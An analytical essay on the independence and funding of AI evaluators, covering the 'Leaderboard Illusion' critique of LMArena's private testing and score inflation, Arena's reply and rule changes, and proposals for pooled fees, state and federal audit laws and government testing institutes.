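In April 2025, the month the founders announced the company, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a detailed criticism of the leaderboard. They analysed about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site to look for unreleased models.

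Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. Cohere would benefit from rules that gave its models more exposure, but much of the evidence comes from public records that others can check.

The researchers found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

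The companies also received very different amounts of data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small developer. A company that hosted its own model could keep every request visitors sent to it, while a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could often get only a fifth of its model's data from Arena.

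To test how much this data improves a model, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests against a Llama model. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Training on Arena data therefore made the model much better at the kind of request found on Arena but did not raise its exam score.

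The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This mattered because visitors' requests changed over time. For example, the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but left the contests early would get little credit for that skill. The evidence that removals favoured closed models is weaker, since the site had removed 80% of closed models and 88–89% of open ones.

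### Why publishing the best of many scores inflates a rank

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Each copy meets different opponents and voters, so its measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The copies might get these scores:

1,184, 1,190, 1,193, 1,196, 1,199, 1,201, 1,204, 1,207, 1,211 and 1,215.

The scores average exactly 1,200, but the company publishes only the 1,215. A rival enters one model with a true score of 1,208 and gets 1,208, so it ranks lower despite having the better model.

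The expected gain depends on the number of copies and the size of the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average gains are as follows.

| Identical copies tested | Average gain from publishing only the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The gain rises quickly at first, then more slowly. It shrinks if the published score includes new votes. Suppose the best of the ten copies has 1,000 votes from private testing and receives 2,000 more after release. The new votes are not biased towards a high score, so the expected advantage falls from 15 points to about 5.

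Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025. They entered two copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators that the two were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepted some of the recommendations but disputed most of the main findings. One disagreement was about the size of the gain from private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated from a simulation that testing ten versions could add about 100 points, but elsewhere it gave a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the versions' scores would vary. By its own analysis, testing 50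 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would disappear as fresh votes came in.

LMArena has the better case on size. But 11 points can still matter when four models fit into a gap of 17.

LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the best of many scores benefits from such chance differences.

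If the versions really differ, choosing the best one is easier to defend. LMArena argued that a good test should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable if visitors' votes represent what other users want. The training experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, though LMArena correctly objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and is not the live leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* called private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules allowed anonymous tests with private results, but they didn't mention that a company could test many versions of one model. The revised paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, still described the practice as undisclosed.

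The dispute over open models' share of the leaderboard was mostly about definitions. LMArena said the share was 40.9% and that the researchers had wrongly put it at 8.8%. But the researchers' estimate of about 9% covered only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said they were trying to meet all requests "within our capacity". In 2025 the site had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had helped xAI or OpenAI test. But a small developer could benefit from the rule on submissions only if it knew about it.

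### How the rules changed

Within weeks, LMArena changed its policy to explicitly allow every company to test several versions of a model (LMArena, 2025). If a company tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the published score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, it extended this warning to every model that had been through anonymous testing (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025).

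A separate dispute about Llama 4 led to another change. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned to appeal to voters, and it ranked second. Users noticed that the released model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score published before the model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

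The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with the newer policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the company receives the results of private tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Remove equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
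| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every model removed from the contests | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these. The preliminary label deals with some of the inflation by warning readers and allowing time for fresh votes, but it doesn't show whether a company tested two versions or fifty. Arena could publish that number without revealing codenames or private scores.

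### What changed when Arena became a company

Most of the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised began before the first investment round in May 2025, so relying on gifts and free model access had not prevented them. The project already depended on AI companies for models, and LMSYS wrote in 2024 that previews of unreleased models encouraged people to visit and vote. A platform that needs popular models has a reason to accommodate the companies that own them, even if it does not charge those companies.

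Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says Arena's revenue grows with the number of tests and votes its customers buy. A limit of three private versions per company would probably reduce those sales, so Arena now has a more direct financial incentive to reject one. It may also have good reasons to do so, such as helping developers improve their models.

Investors add to this pressure. They valued Arena at $3.1 billion, about 31 times its yearly sales, which makes sense only if they expect sales to grow a lot. A non-profit with steady donations, by contrast, could decide that it had tested enough models.

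Arena also has an incentive not to favor its customers. They pay because people trust its ranking, so a scandal could cost Arena far more than one contract. The votes are also blind, and no published evidence shows that a customer has bought a higher rank. Arena's commercial interests are more likely to affect which models appear most often, how many private tests it allows and what it publishes.

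Current rules require at least one public model in every contest and two public models in at least 20% of contests. Unreleased models could therefore appear in up to 80% of contests. The actual share may be much lower, but the rules allow the platform to use most of its visitors' free votes for private testing.

Arena became more open in some ways. It has kept a public log of changes to its method since July 2025, and its policy is more detailed than it was in 2024. But the amount of data it promises to release has gone up and then down:

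- In 2024, LMSYS promised to release 20% of the vote data from time to time, including the requests and answers.
- In May 2025, LMArena promised all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, so that outsiders could reproduce it.
- By April 2026, the policy promised only "a fraction" of the data.

An outsider with a random fifth of the votes could still estimate the ranking, but with margins of error about 2.2 times as wide (√5 ≈ 2.2). When gifts funded the site, all of its code was also public. The current policy mentions only the code for evaluation and ranking.

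So far, the company has survived and grown better than the donation-funded project did. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports 50 million votes and more than 400 new model evaluations in the months after the company's first investment round. According to Latent Space's interview notes, the founders think forming a company was the only way to reach this scale. That may be true of a site with ten million monthly visitors, but a smaller leaderboard could use fewer tokens and still produce a useful ranking.

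### Selling tools beside free research

An evaluator can sell software instead of test results. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for examining records of what AI agents did, and Apollo Research makes Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents. Both tools build on skills the organisations already need for their research, and the buyers could be businesses that use AI agents but whose own products are not evaluated.

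This separation depends on who the customers are. If most of the income comes from hospitals and banks, a harsh report about an AI company risks little of it. If the AI company is the largest customer, the evaluator has the same problem as an auditor who also sells consulting to the company it audits. Transluce received no money from AI companies in 2025, so Docent cannot have made it financially dependent on them that year.

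Selling tools can also take staff time away from research. A paying customer can expect a repair the same day, while readers of a free report may not notice if it is a month late. An evaluator that sells tools should decide in advance how many of its engineers will work on public research. It should also publish its income from the companies it tests separately from its other income.

### Handing the platform to a larger host

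A larger organisation can fund a public platform with income from its other business. Scale AI, which labels training data, launched a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that people in more than 100 countries vote unpaid and get free use of models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. Scale started this leaderboard itself, but a host that takes over an existing one would have to cover similar costs.

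Papers with Code, a free index that linked research papers to their code and to results on standard tests, passed to Facebook when its team joined the company's AI division in 2019. The company, now Meta, kept the site free for more than five years, then closed it in July 2025 and redirected visitors to the code-hosting site GitHub. Hugging Face opened a page of trending papers as a partial replacement.

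The handover gave Papers with Code several years without fundraising, but it let one company, Meta, decide whether to close the site. Meta also develops models, so it had a stake in the results the site listed. A university or library would have fewer such interests, but it might struggle to pay for a site that runs expensive models for millions of people. It could more easily host an archive of results.

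### Closing the platform

Some platforms close because they can't earn enough. Yupp, founded in 2024, had almost the same plan as Arena. It gave people free use of many models and sold AI labs evaluations based on users' activity. IT之家 reports that Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was shutting down because it had not found enough demand for its product. Arena's sales rate more than tripled over roughly the same period, so the market could support at least one such company.

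A platform may also close because its test has stopped being useful. In March 2025, Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on fixed sets of questions. Its maintainers said that the tests were becoming outdated and that the ranking could push developers toward improvements that no longer mattered. More money would not have made the old tests informative, though it would have paid for new ones.

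Closing a platform deliberately can be better than continuing to publish a ranking that is no longer informative, especially if customers or officials still rely on it. The operators can then explain why they are stopping, mark the last scores as final and publish an archive. If they wait until the money runs out, they may have nobody left to do this work.

### What to settle before the money runs short

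#### Who owns the data and the name

Volunteers voted on Chatbot Arena when it was a university project. When the founders announced the company, they promised that the site would remain neutral and open, but neither that announcement nor the one about the first investment covered who owned the earlier votes or the name. A platform can settle ownership while it still runs on donations. For example, it can give its name and existing data to a non-profit, which then licenses them to any later company and can end the licence if the company breaks its promises.

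LMArena warns visitors in its FAQ that it may publish their conversations after removing personal details. Its terms should also explain what happens to unpublished conversations if the site closes or changes owner. Without clear permission to keep them, a successor might have to delete those conversations, which are the most valuable part of the data.

#### What stays open

Public code alone can't replace a public platform. In 2024, anyone could copy Chatbot Arena's software and run a similar site, but a copy would have started with no visitors to supply votes, which are harder to replace than the software, and AI companies could have refused to give it unreleased models.

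A promise to publish "key datasets" or "a fraction" of the data leaves the operator free to release less each year. A stronger promise would specify how much data will be released and when, such as all votes behind the public ranking within three months. The platform could also send each release to a university library so that a new owner could not withdraw it. It might reasonably withhold recent requests for a few months, because companies could train on them to raise their scores.

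#### Who takes over, and when

A platform should reach an agreement with a successor while it still has money. Suppose it has $900,000 in reserve and loses $100,000 a month, so it can run for nine months. If a handover would take five months and an archive would cost another $100,000, the platform needs $600,000 when the handover begins. That leaves at most three months to look for new donors. After that, it should start the handover even if a donor seems interested.

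The agreement should cover contracts with AI companies, because free credits and access to models may not pass to a new operator automatically. It should also name someone to run the final archive if the successor withdraws. If the operators hope to turn the platform into a company instead, they should tell donors and volunteers before accepting more money or votes.

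## Replacing voluntary support with pooled fees, legal duties or public money

An evaluator that relies on donors, customers or free model access can lose any of them at short notice. Several researchers have proposed a steadier arrangement, in which AI companies pay for evaluations but do not choose the evaluators. Governments could also require testing by law or pay for it themselves.

### How companies could pay without choosing their evaluator

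An arrangement of this kind has five steps:

1. Someone sets each company's fee by a published rule, before anyone knows the results.
2. An organisation separate from the companies collects the fees in a pooled fund.
3. A qualifying body decides which evaluators are competent and independent enough to do the work.
4. The fund assigns an evaluator to each job and pays it.
5. A neutral party settles complaints, for example when a company withholds records or disputes a finding.

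The fourth step removes the evaluator's main reason to please the company. It was part of a set of reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

In a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Using a non-profit would help avoid the competition-law problems that can arise when rivals pool resources.

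The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, which would pay the fees voluntarily. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so it leaves the testing to private auditors under government oversight.

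*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and three colleagues, contains the most detailed plan. They want a law that forces companies to pay. Some of them work for AI evaluation organisations, which could gain from the money such a law would raise.

| Step | Industry fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) |
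|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to pay? | No | No, they opt in | Yes, by law |
| What sets the fee? | A share of AI capital spending, such as 0.05% | An industry fee structure | The expected workload, on a sliding scale, with a public body approving the fees |
| Who holds the money? | An independent non-profit | The clearinghouse | A separately governed fund administrator |
| Who qualifies evaluators? | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later | The clearinghouse | A designation and oversight body |
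| Who assigns the work? | The fund | The clearinghouse | A committee under the fund administrator |

Kalkar and colleagues give the fullest description of how evaluators would be assigned. Evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a plan of the questions, methods and evidence they need. The committee would first reject bids that fall short on expertise, staffing or security, then compare the rest on price. A company could object to its evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

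Under their plan, an arbitrator would also make binding decisions on access to information, while a panel of other evaluators would review disputed findings. If a company still failed to supply the evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have a protected channel for reporting interference, and they want penalties for companies that retaliate. They would also move evaluators to a different company after a set period.

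### What a 0.05% levy would raise

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that the top AI companies each spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year on capital projects. Their suggested contribution is

0.0005 × capital spending,

which gives $9.5 million at the lower end and $50 million at the upper end. They compare these amounts to the average audit fees of large American companies.

The table shows what one contribution would cover. It includes the US government's testing centre and the budget section's illustrative evaluator, with its 200-hour tasks.

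| Organisation | Yearly cost | Covered by $9.5 million | Covered by $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI, as planned at launch | $6.5 million | 1.5 times | 7.7 times |
| METR, spending in 2024 | $8.2 million | 1.2 times | 6.1 times |
| Illustrative evaluator | $11.5 million | 0.8 times | 4.3 times |
| US government testing centre | Under $15 million | At least 0.6 times | At least 3.3 times |

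Under the levy, four companies would together pay between $38 million and $200 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than four times what METR spent in 2024, so the levy could support several evaluators.

A contribution of $9.5 million could also replace some free tokens. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The contribution would buy the tokens for almost 24 such investigations. An evaluator with cash could also choose another company's model for the analysis.

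The estimate may be too high, because the $19 billion to $100 billion seems to be total capital spending, while the levy would apply only to spending on general-purpose AI. If half of the $19 billion went on AI, the contribution would be $4.75 million. A company that rents its computing power could also report much less capital spending than one that builds data centres, even if their models are equally dangerous. The fund would need a common definition of the spending that counts and someone to check the companies' figures.

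The levy also might not keep up with testing costs, which more than tripled in the illustrative budget as tasks grew longer. Its income would triple only if capital spending did. If AI investment fell by half, the fund's income would too, probably when donors with AI shares were also becoming poorer. Kalkar and colleagues avoid part of this problem by basing fees on the expected work.

### Why it matters whether companies can leave

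A fund protects evaluators less if companies can stop paying. In the earlier example, an evaluator with $2 million of future work to protect and $5 million to lose if caught could profit from softening a report unless the chance of getting caught was above 40%.

Suppose the same $2 million came from a voluntary fund with five equal contributors. An angry company could not dismiss the evaluator, but it could leave the fund. If the fund then cut every evaluator's work by a fifth, this one would lose $400,000. A lenient report would be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 8% ($400,000 / $5 million). A compulsory fee would remove this threat because the company could not withdraw its money.

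A company that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out of a voluntary fund, so the fund may pay to test the safer companies and miss the one that most needs testing.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a rival model in which the government would set safety standards and licensed evaluators would compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opted in would gain public trust and more legal certainty. But if they could choose their own evaluator, evaluators would have an incentive to be lenient or charge less.

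Professional auditors have raised a similar worry about the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market must protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but price competition did weaken pollution audits in Gujarat.

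Insurers and business customers could create demand for audits without a new law. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, told Kahn that insurers might require an audit before covering an AI company, or a business that relies on its models. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to want an accurate report. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began this way. After a fatal boiler explosion in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI accidents could be global, which makes them harder to insure. They want laws that make developers liable for harm, so that companies have a reason to buy insurance.

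### What existing fees and trusts show

Each of the precedents below covers only part of the proposed arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues describe several of them.

#### Fees for overseeing auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has overseen auditors since the Enron scandal. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay the Board's fees and face legal action if they refuse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public body, oversees the Board.

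The Board is good evidence that a law can make a whole industry pay for oversight. But the fees cover only the supervision of auditors. Companies still arrange their own audits, so the Board provides no evidence for assigning auditors centrally.

#### Fees for reviewing drugs

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. A company that dislikes the agency's decision cannot take its application to a more lenient reviewer in the same country. The closest equivalent in AI would be for companies to pay a government institute a fee to review their safety tests.

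The agency has power over companies because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. A US testing institute without similar authority would find it harder to make companies pay or to act on a bad result. A fee-funded reviewer could also miss bias in tests the company had designed, as can happen with company-sponsored drug trials.

#### Joint funding for pollution research

The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution affects health, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. An AI fund could copy this by having one group commission evaluations and a separate group check their quality.

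Because the institute has two kinds of sponsor, neither pays for everything. But it does research on pollution and doesn't decide whether a particular car may go on sale, so its sponsors usually have less at stake in a single report than an AI company would have just before a major release.

#### Meta's trust for its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before a contract ends early. Meta therefore cannot take back the money or dismiss a member on its own for a decision it dislikes.

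The trust protects only the money that Meta has already given. The Board still relies on Meta for top-ups, and Meta announced another in May 2026. An evaluator with a similar trust could publish a damaging report early in the six years without much financial risk, but the risk would grow as the money ran low. Regular top-ups, due several years before the old money runs out, would make that risk less immediate.

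#### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is a small existing example of pooled funding, combining contributions from AI companies and philanthropists. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it, partly because the independent Meridian Institute ran it at first. The fund is evidence that rival companies can pay into a shared fund under outside management, but not that they would keep paying after it had financed a damaging assessment of one of their own models.

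### What US laws require

The enacted US laws do more to determine who may evaluate AI than to change who pays for the evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed these laws and several bills in the autumn of 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must companies undergo evaluation? | Who qualifies evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | The Government Operations Agency |
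| Illinois's SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 | No named body, but auditors must show technical competence |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | No, it sets up a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, which can approve up to five |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, the largest developers every six months | The Department of Commerce |

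#### California

California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, its criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and its procedures for suspending them. The law expressly does not require any AI company to hire one. A verification organization may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

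California has therefore kept the issuer-pays model and added a rule against the crudest kind of bribe. The rule wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening a report to win next year's contract. But evaluators must report annually any funding changes that affect their independence, which may help the agency notice when an evaluator depends too heavily on one client.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one earlier draft of the bill would have let the state charge evaluators fees to cover its costs, and another would have given certified companies a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but does not have to treat it as conclusive. The software industry group BSA welcomed late amendments that removed a proposed state standards commission, though it still considered a state framework premature.

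#### Illinois

Illinois has the strongest duty. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

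Under the law, the company chooses the auditor. The state can also charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of administering the law, so the money does not go into a fund for evaluators.

A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company of that size, and a thorough evaluation of AI capabilities can cost millions of dollars. An audit of paperwork and procedures will probably cost less, and skipping it could also damage the company's reputation. But the penalties alone may not persuade every company to pay for an expensive audit.

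#### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's pilot lets approved evaluators assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to volunteer.

The federal FRONTIER AI Act would go further than Illinois by requiring licensed evaluators and two assessments a year. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws.

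Licensing determines which evaluators are eligible, but someone still has to choose one for each company. Kalkar and colleagues list no pooled fund or central assignment of evaluators in either the Connecticut pilot or the federal bill. They conclude that building bodies to handle both is as much a part of the job as approving the evaluators.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds the practical objection to the federal bill that oversight begins too late unless checks are truly independent and records are made at the time of each decision. An assessor who arrives every six months cannot easily reconstruct what staff knew about a model when they approved it.

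### Government institutes and public grants

Governments can also pay for testing with tax money. The main US institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before taking its current name.

CAISSI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNN, the centre has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. The roughly $71 million recently committed to METR is nearly five times the centre's yearly funding, though it may have to last several years.

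The centre also lacks authority. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre's technical staff have a reputation as some of the best in Washington, but neither the government nor AI companies are legally required to act on their results. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Passing the bill would make the centre harder to close, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

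The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre outside the normal agency structure. Its work for the Department of Commerce would include developing ways to evaluate AI models. The centre could compete with industry for staff, which could ease the hiring problem that government shares with METR.

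Public money also goes to non-profits. METR has British and European support, but neither amount is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would lose if either funder withdrew. A grant can let the evaluator choose its questions and publish the answers, while a contract usually buys a particular service. Governments that want independent public results should pay for at least some of this work through grants that give the evaluator a written right to publish.

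### Objections to compulsory fees and public money

#### Political control

A public institute that is independent of AI companies can still depend on politicians. In May 2026, CAISSI deleted the notice of its new testing agreements from its website a few days after publishing it. CNN reported that the White House had requested the deletion because of a planned executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story that officials then told the centre to pause its public reports on models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

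None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result. But a pause on publishing keeps results from the public, and the centre's staff could not overrule it. A compulsory fund would be open to some of the same political interference, because politicians would write its law and could influence appointments to the body that approves its fees. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues allow for a qualifying body outside government. Fixed terms and a legal duty to publish would also help.

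#### Budget cuts

In February 2025, staff cuts threatened the US institute, and critics told Fortune (2025) that losing it would badly damage the government's ability to study AI safety. The institute survived that round of cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credited its survival to resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise.

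That episode also shows how budget cuts can create a conflict of interest. Elon Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting effort while his company xAI had an agreement to work with the institute. An evaluator whose budget depends on the owner of a company it tests has a reason to be cautious about criticizing that company, even if the money comes from taxpayers. Compulsory fees would protect an institute from some cuts, but only if the law stopped politicians from spending them elsewhere.

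#### Capture of the fund

A pooled fund removes the financial tie between a company and its evaluator, but if companies could influence the fund's managers, they could affect every evaluator at once. With many separate donors, an evaluator that one of them dislikes can look for money elsewhere.

Koivula and Tlaie's plan is the most exposed to company influence, because an industry body would start the fund and companies would help shape its rules for evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and evaluators from governing the fund, limit companies to technical advice and have an outside auditor check the accounts every year. The fund's administrator would not see the findings, which would make it harder to reward lenient evaluators. Companies could still lobby legislators over what the evaluations cover. For example, a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only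 on imminent catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company that passes a narrow test can tell customers and courts that independent experts have checked its product. The public statement for each evaluation should therefore list what the evaluator did not examine, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

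#### Barriers to small evaluators

Large firms can more easily afford licences, security checks and staff certificates. A small team that understands Kiswahili or medical records might do better work on its subject but fail to meet the general requirements. Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to an evaluator's size, approve evaluators for particular subjects and let small ones join larger groups. They would also reserve part of the fund for newcomers and shared methods.

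The timing of payments could still shut out small evaluators. Suppose an assessment costs $100,000 a month for nine months, and the fund pays $300,000 at the end of every three months. The evaluator would have to cover the first $300,000 itself. A large accounting firm could do so easily, but a new non-profit might have to turn down the job. If the fund collected its fees in advance, it could pay the first instalment on the day work began.

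#### Work that nobody commissions

A fund pays for the evaluations its rules cover, and those rules reflect the risks that legislators already know about. Legislators would not have required METR's trial of whether AI tools make programmers faster, and a legal duty to audit safety procedures does not fund a public leaderboard or a new mathematics test.

A compulsory system could give the public less information than today's voluntary one. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a short statement on each evaluation and combined findings that do not identify companies. Under today's voluntary system, METR's Frontier Risk Report ran to more than 300 pages, even though the companies controlled their own evidence. Legislators who want the public to benefit should let evaluators publish everything that isn't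 confidential.

### What donations could still do best

If companies had to pay for routine evaluations, donors could stop subsidising those evaluations and spend their money on work that a pooled fund would not cover. An unrestricted donation lets researchers follow a surprising result without asking a committee to approve a new plan. It can also pay for early versions of a test, before anyone knows whether the method is good enough to write into law.

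Donors could also fund testing for risks and people that the legal definitions leave out. The Illinois law addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition might never include the harm from a chatbot that gives many people slightly wrong medical advice, or from a model that detects fraud well in English but badly in Kiswahili.

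Donors could also check the fund itself by paying evaluators that take none of its money to repeat a random sample of its evaluations. If the fund spent $40 million a year on evaluations, repeating a tenth of them would cost about $4 million. This would be easy for public models, but for unreleased ones the law would have to give the second evaluator access as well.

For now, evaluators also need donations because they have to hire people and build tests before any compulsory fees arrive. A donor could offer a two- or three-year grant that shrinks as the evaluator's other income grows, so that the evaluator doesn't lose the whole grant at once.
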